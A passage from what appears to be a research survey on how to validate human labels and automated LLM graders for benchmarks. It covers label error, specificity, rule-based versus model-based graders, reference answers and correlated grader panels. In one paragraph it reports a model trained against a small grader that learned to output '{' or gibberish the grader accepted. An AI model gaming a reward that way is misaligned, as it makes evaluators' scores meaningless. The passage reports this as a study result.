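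The information labellers see also affects their judgments. A reference answer speeds up their work, but its mistakes carry over into the labels. Lasik and colleagues showed their experts the official answer and let them discard faulty questions, and the experts discarded 167 of 1,200 samples. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) instead hid the stored label and every model's verdict from their annotator, and shuffled the order of the responses. The annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but not a language model. Hiding which model wrote a response is also wise, since *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that users' ratings reflect their expectations more than the model's performance.

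Evaluators can't detect disagreement when each response has only one label. Two labels can reveal a disagreement but not settle it, and 94% of HealthBench cases have two. Evaluators with three or more labels usually take a majority or an average, or ask a senior person to decide. Lasik and colleagues also gave all six experts the same 15 control items and dropped one expert whose answers differed from the rest. The other five agreed closely on those items (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.92), though dropping the most unusual labeller is bound to raise agreement.

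Some researchers re-examine the responses on which the human labeller and the grader disagree. For *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code, researchers labelled 138 responses without seeing the model judge's output, then re-examined every response where they and the judge differed. The judge agreed with 94% of the resulting labels. Suppose that people err on 5% of responses and a grader errs on 7%, independently. They agree on 88.7% before re-examination. If re-examination always finds the correct label, agreement rises to 93.4%, close to the grader's true accuracy of 93%. The method overstates the grader's accuracy if the grader's verdict sways the re-examiner, or if people and the grader often make the same mistake, because nobody re-examines the responses on which they agree.

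### Why labellers disagree

Labellers sometimes disagree because one of them has skimmed past a "not" or clicked the wrong button. That labeller would probably give a different label on a second look. In other cases the labeller doesn't know enough to judge the response, which calls for a specialist rather than a second look. More or better labellers reduce both problems. If three people each err independently on 5% of responses, their majority vote is wrong on about 0.7%.

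The remaining disagreements arise because the criterion doesn't settle the case. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows that an item can have several correct ratings, depending on how a rater reads the instructions, and its examples include factuality. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and a model judge applied the same procedure to citations but differed on those that gave a preprint's identifier instead of the published paper's. Only the person counted these as partial matches, since both identifiers belong to versions of the same work.

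Adding labellers doesn't resolve such cases. Suppose 60% of qualified people would accept "1961" as an answer to "When was Barack Obama born?" A majority of three labellers would accept it about 65% of the time, and a majority of several hundred almost always would. With that many labellers the label is stable, but they still disagree, and the evaluator has used a vote to decide how much detail the test requires. It would be better to set the required level of detail in a written rule.

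HealthBench gives some idea of how much each cause contributes. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. If every dispute came from independent mistakes about a fixed true label, each physician would have to be wrong about 13% of the time. But the rate of disagreement depends on the prompt. Physicians had separately tagged some of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involve:

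| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Physicians apparently disagree more about a response when the case is incomplete or unclear, but not when the medicine is unsettled. Benchmark writers can make cases clearer and more complete, but this would probably reduce disagreement only slightly, because the tags marking these kinds of uncertainty explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Differences in how strictly physicians grade aren't the main cause either. Differences between physicians account for 2.4% of the variation in labels, and removing the votes of seven outliers changed the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

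Most of the variation is specific to the case, and it's unclear how much of it comes from slips, since no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a pathology study in which doctors re-read biopsies with borderline abnormal cells and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians grading chatbot responses are nearly that inconsistent on borderline cases, slips could explain much of the disagreement.

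### A perfect grader with a specificity of 68%

Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and a grader marks every response without error. Human labelers mislabel 5% of the correct responses and 5% of the incorrect ones.

| | People mark correct | People mark incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly correct (grader accepts) | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Truly incorrect (grader rejects) | 5 | 95 | 100 |
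| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who treats the human labels as true computes specificity from the 140 responses in the second column. The grader rejected 95 of them, so its measured specificity is 95/140 = 67.9%. It rightly accepted the other 45, which were correct responses that people had marked incorrect by mistake. Measured sensitivity falls only slightly, to 855/860 = 99.4%. Youden's J is therefore measured as 0.67 instead of 1.

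Specificity takes nearly all the damage because correct responses outnumber incorrect ones nine to one. The same error rate produces 45 mistakes on correct responses and only 5 on incorrect ones, and those 45 land in a small group. In general, if the model's true accuracy is *a* and people err at rate *h*, a perfect grader's measured specificity is

(1 − a)(1 − h) / [(1 − a)(1 − h) + ah].

| Model's true accuracy | Measured specificity, people err on 5% | Measured specificity, people err on 1% |
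|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| 80% | 82.6% | 96.1% |
| 90% | 67.9% | 91.7% |
| 95% | 50.0% | 83.9% |

The better the model under test, the more careful the labellers have to be. If they make errors at the same rate as the model, half of the responses they mark incorrect are actually correct.

Human error also makes differences between graders look smaller than they are. The earlier example grader, with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85, would reject 83 of the 140 responses, for a measured specificity of 59%. That is only 9 points below the perfect grader's measured specificity, although the true gap is 15 points.

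An evaluator who knows the human error rate can undo the damage, provided that people and grader err independently. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give the method. Let *x* be the share of all responses that are correct and accepted by the grader, and *y* the share that are incorrect and accepted. In the example, people and grader both accept 85.5% of responses, and the grader alone accepts another 4.5%, so

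0.95x + 0.05y = 0.855
0.05x + 0.95y = 0.045.

The solution is x = 0.9 and y = 0. The model's true accuracy can be calculated similarly from the people's own acceptance rate of 86%, which gives (0.86 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 0.90. The grader therefore accepts every correct response and no incorrect ones. The people's 5% error rate is difficult to establish because doing so takes a further set of responses with more reliable labels. Choi and colleagues note that one label of unknown reliability per response is generally not enough to determine the model's accuracy.

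### When people and graders make the same mistakes

It is a strong assumption that human and model errors are independent. A fluent falsehood or a wrong reference answer can lead a person and a model to make the same grading mistake, and shared mistakes make the model look like a better grader than it is. In the next table, the model is again right 90% of the time and people err on 5% of responses.

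| Grader | True specificity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100% | 68% |
| Errs on 5%, independently of people | 95% | 66% |
| Errs on 5%, half of them the people's mistakes | 95% | 82% |
| Errs on exactly the responses where people err | 95% | 100% |

An evaluator choosing from this table by measured specificity would pick the grader that copies people's mistakes over the one that makes none. The correction by Choi and colleagues doesn't help, because it assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent of people's. For the grader in the last row, it gives a negative share of incorrect responses accepted, so the evaluator can at least tell that something is wrong. With less overlap, the corrected specificity can be plausible but still too high. If the grader repeats 10% of people's mistakes, the corrected specificity is about 98%, when the true figure is 95%.

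The claim that a model agrees with people better than people agree with each other can also mislead. Two people who err independently on 5% of responses agree 90.5% of the time. Either of them would agree with the majority of three other such people 94.3% of the time, because the majority is more accurate than one person. A model that errs just as often would also reach 94.3%, and comparing that with the 90.5% would make it look better than people when it is only as good. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* found more agreement between judge and people than among the people, and gives the averaging of human judgments as the likely reason. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that where human raters disagree, comparing a judge with pooled labels often makes the judge appear to match or surpass them.

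### What a second look at disputes finds

When a grader and a person disagree, a third party can re-examine the response. The adjudication is blind if the third party doesn't know who gave which verdict. It takes less work to have a second person label a sample blind and see how much the two people differ.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 exam solutions by high-school students for *RealMath-Eval*, and experts marked them against a step-by-step scheme. A second marker re-marked 50 of them blind and gave the same mark on 82%. The reported mean squared difference of 0.18 implies that the marks on the other nine differed by one point each. The best of four model judges matched the expert's mark on only 38% of the full set, and every judge was off by two points or more on at least 26%. Human inconsistency can't explain a gap that large, even allowing for the small sample. Re-marking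 measures only consistency, though, so both markers could have misapplied the scheme in the same way.

Mao and colleagues also examined the 64 scripts on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In the largest group, 26 scripts, the discrepancy concerned how heavily to penalise an error. The model often gave partial credit after a calculation mistake even though the marking scheme explicitly allowed none.

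Li and colleagues compared JEV, a cheap commercial judge, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and had a person adjudicate benchmark labels to find out whether the differences came from the judges or the labels. From a subset of 990 items, they took all 163 on which at least one judge contradicted the stored label, and added 20 controls on which neither did. One team member judged all 183 blind. They had planned to use a second person but used Claude Fable 5.1 instead, and an author settled the 39 items on which the model and the team member disagreed.

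JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick the better of two responses. On 69 pairs, only one of the two judges matched the stored label, GPT-6 on 60 and JEV on nine. The adjudication favoured GPT-6 on 57 of the 69 and JEV on one, and was indecisive on 11. It agreed with 56 of the 60 labels that had credited GPT-6, but with only one of the nine that had credited JEV. GPT-6's lead was therefore real, and slightly larger than the labels had indicated.

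HaluEval, which tests whether a judge can tell if an answer is supported by a given text, gave the opposite result. Both judges contradicted the label on 26 answers, and according to the adjudication, they were right on 24 of them. Replacing the faulty labels raised JEV's score on 240 answers from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, putting GPT-6 ahead. The corrected scores may be somewhat too high, because the judges kept the credit where both agreed with a wrong label, and only six of the controls came from HaluEval.

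Some items also had no single right label. The adjudication was indecisive on 36 of the 183 items. These included 10 of the 15 JudgeBench pairs on which both judges contradicted the label, mostly because both responses were acceptable and more expertise could not have identified a "correct" choice.

Experts and model judges can apply different criteria without anyone noticing, as a study of Polish medical exams shows. Lasik and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into open ones by removing the options. Their experts accepted 220 of 743 answers, while the model judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accepted 270. To find out why people and models differ, a senior physician reviewed 74 answers on which one expert had contradicted the unanimous verdict of seven model judges. In three cases, the official answer was out of date. The table covers the other 71, and an answer can appear in more than one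 row.

| Feature of the answer | Answers | Expert accepted | Expert rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in unnecessary extra content | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Valid reading of the question, but not the one behind the key | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Less specific than the key | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Non-existent medical term | 14 | 2 | 12 |
| Real medical term used wrongly | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Misspelt medical term | 10 | 1 | 9 |

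In these disagreements, the grading models were unanimous, so they all accepted the answers that the expert rejected and rejected those that the expert accepted. The experts often rejected answers that contained the official one because something else in them was wrong, such as a faulty explanation or an invented Polish–Latin term. The graders mostly checked whether the expected content was there. The experts were more lenient than the graders when a question had lost its context. Three questions had originally asked which of the listed statements was false. Without the list, the models under test made up their own false statements, which was a fair answer to the question as worded.

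This review wasn't blind, because the physician saw each expert's decision and any comments. It can therefore help explain the disputes but doesn't settle them. The expert whom Lasik and colleagues had dropped accounts for 28 of the 71 cases, including 13 of the 20 alternative readings. The pattern remains when that expert's cases are excluded, though the numbers are smaller. Some of the experts' rejections would be errors under the SimpleQA Verified rule, which ignores additions unless they contradict the reference, but a physician worried about patients might reasonably reject the same answers.

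### When the adjudicator is a model

Adjudicating disputed grades by hand is slow, and one alternative is to give them to a stronger model. Grayzel (2026) tried this in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, using 1,000 olympiad proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7, with 6 or more counting as a pass. Three cheap models graded each proof, which passed only if all three passed it. This verdict differed from the expert's on 121 proofs. GPT-5.5 then re-graded 40 of those without seeing the earlier grades.

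| Dispute | All disputes | Re-graded | GPT-5.5 agrees with the expert | GPT-5.5 agrees with the judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges pass, expert fails | 45 | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Judges fail, expert passes | 76 | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Total | 121 | 40 | 22 | 18 |

The sample overrepresents disputes of the first kind. After weighting to represent all 121 disputes, GPT-5.5 agrees with the judges in about 48% of them. If GPT-5.5 were always right, and the undisputed verdicts were also right, the judges' true accuracy would be about 94%, compared with the 88% measured from the expert labels. This large difference rests on only 40 verdicts from one model.

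Blinding prevents the adjudicator from deferring to the expert or the judges, but it doesn't make the adjudicator's errors independent of theirs. Suppose GPT-5.5 agrees with the judges 90% of the time when they are right. If it repeats only 10% of their mistakes, the 48% figure implies that the expert was right in about 53% of the disputes. If it repeats 40% of them, the expert was right in about 84%. The 40 verdicts are consistent with both rates, and only reliable human labels on some of the disputes could show which is closer. Models do miss the same errors. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), fourteen models checked labels that other models had generated, and all fourteen missed the same 26% of the invalid ones.

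An adjudicator that uses the judges' instructions also has the same limits. Grayzel's judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Of the 45 proofs that they passed and the expert failed, the expert gave 32 a grade of 4 or 5. A judge that found such a proof mostly right had to either give it 1 or pass it. GPT-5.5 used the same prompt, so when it agreed with the expert that a disputed proof should fail, it gave 0 or 1, even if the expert had given 4 or 5.

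Many of the decisions each depended on a single technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it. A stronger model can find that point, which saves a human grader time, but it can't decide what the olympiad's rules should allow. Someone also has to check a random sample of the other 879 proofs, on which the judges and the expert agreed, for mistakes they share.

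## How automated graders reach a verdict

Few evaluators can afford to have people grade every response, so a program or a model usually grades them all. Automated graders differ in the information they receive and the comparison they make, and each kind tends to err in its own direction.

Suppose a test question is "Which real numbers satisfy x² < 9?" and the reference answer is "x is greater than −3 and less than 3". One model correctly responds, "A number works if its absolute value is below 3." Another responds, "x is greater than −3 and less than 9", which is wrong but matches eight of the reference's nine words. In the last four rows of the table, we assume a competent model, which may still make mistakes.

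| Grader | What it compares | Correct, reworded | Wrong, similar | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option-letter extraction | a letter found in the response with the stored letter | rejects | rejects | rejects answers it can't read |
| Exact match after normalisation | two tidied strings | rejects | rejects | rejects rewordings |
| Word overlap with a threshold | the words in each answer | rejects | accepts | errs both ways |
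| Symbolic comparison | two parsed formulas | rejects | rejects | rejects unusual formats |
| Trained equivalence model | response with reference | accepts | rejects | errs both ways, and nonsense can fool it |
| Prompted model with a reference | response with reference | accepts | rejects | repeats the reference's mistakes |
| Prompted model without one | response with what the model can work out | accepts | rejects, if it can solve the problem | accepts wrong answers |
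| Rubric grader | response with a list of requirements | accepts | gives part of the marks | credits unmet requirements |

### Graders that follow fixed rules

On a multiple-choice test, the program looks for the letter of the chosen option in the response and compares it with the stored answer. It can pick out the wrong letter. For example, the correct response above begins with the word "A", so a program that takes the first stand-alone capital letter would record option A.

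Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, tested two ways of extracting the same model's answers to the same civics questions. The model scored 20.8% when a program searched its free text for a letter, and 93.9% when the instructions told it to put its letter in a marked box. The responses also differed because the instructions did, but some of the program's failures were misreadings, including one where it returned "W", which wasn't an option.

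A grader that accepts only boxed answers marks any answer outside the box wrong, even if it is correct. One small Taiwanese model used the box on only 32% of exam questions and scored 16.5%, while a lenient search of the same responses gave a score of 47.9%. The lenient score is probably closer to the model's true accuracy, because about half of its boxed answers were right. Until October 2026, the public leaderboard used the boxed answer where there was one and the lenient search elsewhere, which rewarded models for ignoring the format. A model that used the box 6% of the time ranked two places above one that used it 95% of the time. When the benchmark's developers dropped the lenient search, 49 of 215 published scores changed by more than ten points.

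Even a correctly extracted letter can overstate what a model knows, because the model may pick the right option without being able to produce the answer unaided. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a model the same maths problems with and without options. Agreement between multiple-choice verdicts and free-form correctness was only 0.26 on Scott's π, a relative of Cohen's kappa that estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled rates. In 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the right option but gave a wrong answer without the options. The options themselves also carry clues. A classifier that saw only the options got 41% on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test where guessing gives 10%.

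Exact matching grades answers that weren't chosen from a list of options. The program lowercases the model's answer and the reference answer, strips punctuation and words like "the", and checks whether the results are identical. It rarely accepts a wrong answer, but it rejects nearly every rewording, which is why it rejected 82% of the correct answers that Feng and colleagues scored. Each additional rule for tidying answers lets the program accept some more correct answers but can also make it accept wrong ones. For example, a program that strips all punctuation turns −3 into 3, so it accepts either for the other.

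Word overlap relaxes the requirement that every word match. Precision *P* is the share of the response's words that appear in the reference, and recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that appear in the response. The score combines them,

F1 = 2PR/(P + R),

and the grader accepts anything above a chosen threshold. After the program drops the "A", the correct response has nine words, of which two ("is" and "3") are in the reference, so its F1 is 0.22. The wrong response gets 0.89. No threshold accepts the correct response and rejects the wrong one. Longer responses also tend to score lower, because extra words reduce *P*.

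For mathematics, a program can parse the model's answer and the reference answer as formulas and check whether they are equal, so that 1/2 matches 0.5. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested two such programs, and a simpler one that mostly compares strings, on answers to problems from four maths collections. GPT-4o supplied the true labels, after a check in which it agreed closely with two human annotators (a kappa of 0.93). Hugging Face's program accepted about 95% of correct answers on the easiest collection, 88% on the hardest, Skywork-OR1, and 47% on a set of general science questions. One rejected answer was "45°" where the reference had π/4, and another wrote out n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 where the reference had the symbol for choosing four things from n.

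Sensitivity also fell as the models under test got stronger. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to harder problems that only strong models solve and whose answers the rules misjudge. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) adds that Hugging Face's program can fail on problems with several answers, and that parsing a reference answer can change the expression.

These programs rarely accept a wrong answer, but the usual evidence for this is precision, which is easy to misread because it also depends on how many responses were correct to begin with. On Skywork-OR1, 98.8% of the answers that Hugging Face's program accepted were correct. That precision corresponds to a specificity of about 98% if 64% of all responses were correct, but only about 80% if 95% were. The 64% is an estimate from one of the study's baselines, a random guesser run on the answers that the program had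 rejected. About 18% of the answers the guesser accepted were correct, so roughly 18% of all the rejected answers must have been correct.

### Graders that use a model

A trained equivalence model, such as Omni-Judge, is a language model, often a small one, that developers have trained on labelled pairs of responses and reference answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared several of these with language models not trained for this task and with two-stage graders, in which a model re-examines only the responses that the rules reject. The specificities below are estimates from the published precision, using the 64% figure.

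| Grader on Skywork-OR1 | Sensitivity | Specificity (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face rules | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, untrained | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| xVerify-3B, trained | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| general-verifier (1.5B), trained | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Rules, then general-verifier | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Adding a second stage can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Here the trade is a good one, because sensitivity rises by ten points and specificity falls by one or two. Training may not account for all of the improvement, though, since only the trained models were shown the question.

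Trained graders can accept meaningless answers. Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained a small grader and then used it to reward another model during training. That model learned to output a single "{" or a long run of gibberish, which the grader accepted. This is less of a risk for a benchmark's grader, because the models under test usually haven't trained against it. One exception is *WirelessMathBench-XL*, in which Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with rewards from the same family of grader that later scored them. They warn that those scores show only what the models learned under that grader.

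A general-purpose model can do the same comparison from written instructions. Chandak and colleagues call this answer matching, and it does not need a large model. On maths problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model given the reference answer agreed with a rule-based check at π = 0.97. DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion parameters, reached 0.98 with the reference answer and only 0.72 without it. Comparing two answers is generally easier than working out whether one is right. One exception is a problem that asks for any graph containing a loop, where checking the response directly is easier than matching it to a stored graph.

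Two people also graded 800 free-form responses to questions from MMLU-Pro and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The better matchers agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. But the people graded by comparing each response with the reference, because they generally could not judge the science themselves. Chandak and colleagues also dropped questions without a single specific answer, which removed more than half of the questions. The result is strong evidence that models can match answers to a key, but it doesn't show how well they grade when the key is wrong or incomplete.

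Without a reference, a grader has to judge for itself whether a response is right, and it tends to mark the response correct. *JUDGEBOARD* (Bi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) asked open models to grade another model's answers to maths problems. It reports specificity, the accuracy on wrong answers, separately. The sensitivities below are calculated from the overall accuracies, which are consistent with a set of 97 right and 93 wrong algebra answers.

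| Grader without a reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All five graders accept nearly every correct answer, so they differ mainly in how many wrong answers they catch. The worst performs almost like the accept-everything grader from the first section. Chandak and colleagues found that the stronger DeepSeek v3 and OpenAI's o4-mini also tend to accept wrong answers, which made up over 80% of their errors when they graded without a reference.

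Rubric graders are used when no single reference answer can cover every acceptable response. An expert writes a list of requirements, and the grading model decides whether the response meets each one. *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, checked its grader on 200 such decisions. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5% of them (a kappa of 0.82), while the grader agreed with one reviewer on 89.5% (0.69) and with the other on 87.0% (0.64). The grader's most common error was to credit a requirement that the reviewers thought unmet. The benchmark's developers consider leniency better than strictness for ranking models, but it isn't clear why, since either kind of error shrinks the gap between two models.

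The accuracy of a verdict depends on how the grader's decisions are combined as well as on how accurate each one is. Suppose a rubric has five requirements, and the grader has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.85 on each, with independent errors. If a response must meet all five to pass, a perfect response passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 77%, and a response that misses one requirement passes with probability 0.15 × 0.95⁴, or 12%. Requiring all five therefore makes a grader that is lenient on single requirements strict overall. If the benchmark instead awards one point per requirement, a response that meets none still gets 0.75 of a point on average.

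The accuracy of rubric grading also depends on who wrote the response. Mao and colleagues ran the same graders on high-school students' exam scripts and on models' solutions to the same problems. The graders made large errors on 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the models'. Validating such a grader on students' work would therefore understate its accuracy on model responses, and good results on model responses wouldn't justify using it in a school.

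### Inside a grading prompt

Huang, Zeng and colleagues print the instructions they gave GPT-4o for labelling. The grader receives the question, the reference answer and an "extracted answer", which an earlier step has pulled out of the full response. It must decide whether the two answers are equivalent, given the question, but needn't answer the question itself. It reviews the question and reference, compares the answers, explains its reasoning step by step, and ends with 1 for equivalent or 0 for not.

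Each of these choices affects the grader's errors. The grader receives only the extracted answer, so a long, confident argument can't influence it, but it also can't correct the error if the extraction step picked the wrong line. Telling it not to solve the problem keeps its verdicts close to the reference answer, even when that answer is wrong. With only two labels, a refusal counts as wrong. The prompt has no worked examples and no rule on rounding or hedging, so the verdict on answers such as "0.785" for π/4 or "45° or maybe 60°" depends on the grader.

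The SimpleQA prompt from Wei and colleagues settles many of these points in advance with a third label, a rule on significant figures and worked examples. Huang, Zeng and colleagues gave smaller grader models a version of the maths prompt that omits the question, to stop them from overthinking, and includes an instruction to reject nonsense such as a random string.

Most rules an evaluator might add make the grader more lenient or more strict. Lenient rules make it accept correct responses it would otherwise reject, but also some wrong ones.

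| Instruction | A correct response it rescues | A wrong response it can let in |
|---|---|---|
| Allow 1% either way on numbers | 8,333 where the reference has 8,282 | 1912 as the year of something that happened in 1905 |
| Take missing units from the question | "45" when the question asks for degrees | "45" from a model that had worked in the wrong unit |
| Ignore everything after the direct answer | the right date with a slip in an aside | the right date with an invented source |
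| Accept if the reference appears anywhere | a long answer that ends correctly | "45° or 60°" |

Whether the right-hand column contains errors depends on the criterion. An evaluator who cares only about the date wouldn't mind the invented source.

Evaluators who tune a grader's prompt by raw agreement tend to end up with one that is too lenient. Suppose 90% of the responses in the human-checked sample are correct, and a new instruction raises sensitivity by 2 points but lowers specificity by 10. Agreement rises by 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8 points, so the change looks like an improvement, even though J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) falls by 8 points. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a test of 21 judges from nine providers, reports that validation in practice relies on raw agreement.

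### What makes a model-based grader accurate

The best evidence on this comes from *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025). Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an older benchmark. Six models answered all 200. Three annotators marked each response, with instructions to fail it if any part was wrong. The researchers set aside the 14% of responses on which they reached no clear verdict. Five of the six models then acted as graders. Because each grader had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table shows the graders' agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

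| Grader | Could answer, no reference | Could answer, human reference | Couldn't answer, no reference | Couldn't answer, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Graders without a reference did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer themselves. A human reference fixed most of this, and the small Qwen model with a reference graded better than GPT-4o without one. Kappa depends on the share of responses that are wrong, which probably differs between the two groups of questions, so the first row doesn't show that GPT-4o grades better on questions it can't answer.

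Current models could answer many more of the questions than these older ones, so they would presumably grade the answers better unaided. The advantage is smaller on new benchmarks, because developers fill them with questions that the best models get wrong, and a grader from the same generation often can't answer them either.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared references on the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, pooling results from all five graders. Kappa was 0.69 with human references, 0.61 with GPT-4o's own human-verified answers, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the human references were edited to contain a mistake, mostly because graders rejected correct responses. Occasionally a grader detected the mistake and did not follow the reference.

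An unverified model answer is therefore a risky reference. When GPT-4o had to pick the better of two responses to a question it couldn't answer, its kappa was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own wrong answer as the reference. Faulty references also occur in practice. Of the 40 questions from the older benchmark, 15 had GPT-4-written references that were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

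One good reference helps a grader more than adding further references does. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) tested eleven open models on choosing the better of two responses. Their average accuracy was 81.4% with one reference and 82.3% when they voted over five references. The responses were to instruction-following tasks, and one good example may convey most of what a grader needs for those. Extra references should matter more for factual questions with several distinct right answers.

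Reasoning before the verdict also helps, at least when the grader has something to work out. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) tested Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters on choosing the better response. Letting them reason raised accuracy by about ten points for less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised accuracy less and took more than eight times the computation. For simple comparisons with a reference, reasoning can make a very small model worse. On Skywork-OR1, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had a sensitivity of 0.72, compared with 0.88 for an ordinary model of the same size. Huang, Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning model overthinking easy cases. At 7 billion parameters, the reasoning model did slightly better than the ordinary one.

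The information in a grading prompt seems to matter more than its wording. Krumdick and colleagues repeated their grading with paraphrased instructions and found no meaningful difference. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) varied whether the prompt included the question. Its graders sorted 330 answers into correct, incomplete and incorrect. By the stricter of two counts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model matched the human label on 165 answers without the question and 179 with it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the question, matched on 227. By the looser count, the two models were nearly level, at 280 and 277. The stronger model's advantage was apparently in telling complete answers from incomplete ones.

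Changing the grading model can have a larger effect on the final score. In an early test of the wireless-maths benchmark, Li, Liu and colleagues found that the largest change from swapping graders was between 3.4 and 9.3 points, depending on the model being graded.

A grader can also give different verdicts on the same prompt, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random. *SECQUE* (2025), a benchmark of financial analysis, runs its grader five times with identical settings and combines the scores. Krumdick and colleagues took the majority verdict of five runs. Combining runs reduces random variation but doesn't correct bias. If a grader accepts a certain wrong response in 30% of runs, a majority of five accepts it only 16% of the time. If it accepts the response in 70% of runs, voting makes the error more likely, and the majority accepts it 84% of the time.

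An evaluator can also turn off the grader's randomness, as Chandak and colleagues did. This makes the verdicts nearly repeatable but not more accurate, just as a grader that accepts every answer is perfectly consistent but often wrong. Repeated runs are still useful because split verdicts identify borderline responses that a person should review.

### Rules or models

The main argument for rule-based graders is that anyone can rerun them and see why they gave a verdict. In an evaluation by Huang, Chen and colleagues, the first prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, a traditional Chinese ordinal that works like the letter A. Mistral-Large-675B copied it and answered in Chinese ordinals throughout, which left it in last place with 58.2%. Because the grading rule was simple, the researchers could trace the problem and found that, on one subject, 827 of the 828 unreadable responses were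 real answers written as Chinese ordinals. Translating them into letters gave a predicted score of 83.4%. With a corrected prompt, the model scored 83.9% and moved to first place. Another model had lost only 17 of its 60,389 responses to the same faulty prompt.

A model-based grader would probably have understood the ordinals and avoided the problem. When it makes a mistake, though, there is no rule to inspect, and its written explanation may not reflect how it reached the verdict. If the grader is a hosted model, the company can also update or withdraw it, after which nobody can reproduce the scores. Chandak and colleagues point out that small open models now match answers well enough to solve the reproducibility problem, since anyone can keep a copy. They didn't test whether a model could game the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

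The choice between rule-based and model-based graders depends mostly on the kind of answer being graded. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) used both to train models and found that a strong model-based grader was highly important when answers were harder to verify, but had less of an advantage on competition problems with plain numerical answers. Rules are poorly suited to grading a financial model in a spreadsheet. *FrontierFinance* (2026) gives its grading model an expert's rubric, a tool for reading Excel files and access to company filings.

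Where rules do work, an evaluator can run both a rule-based and a model-based grader on the same responses. Li, Liu and colleagues report a model-based score and use the score from a strict format-matching program as a lower bound. The program accepts very few wrong answers. If the model is too lenient, the wrong answers it accepts will mostly be among the responses that the program rejects, and a person can check a sample of those.

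## Using several graders when their mistakes overlap

An evaluator who doubts a single grader can run several and take the majority verdict. Suppose three graders are each right on 90% of responses and err independently. The majority is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same response, which happens 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of the time. If the three always err together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, no better than one grader. Averaging a metric over several judges likewise does not remove the errors they share. Panels of language models fall between fully independent and fully shared errors, and recent measurements place them closer to fully shared.

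### How many independent graders a panel is worth

Let *r* be the average correlation between two graders' errors: 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err on the same responses. A formula from survey sampling then gives the effective number of graders in a panel of *n*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

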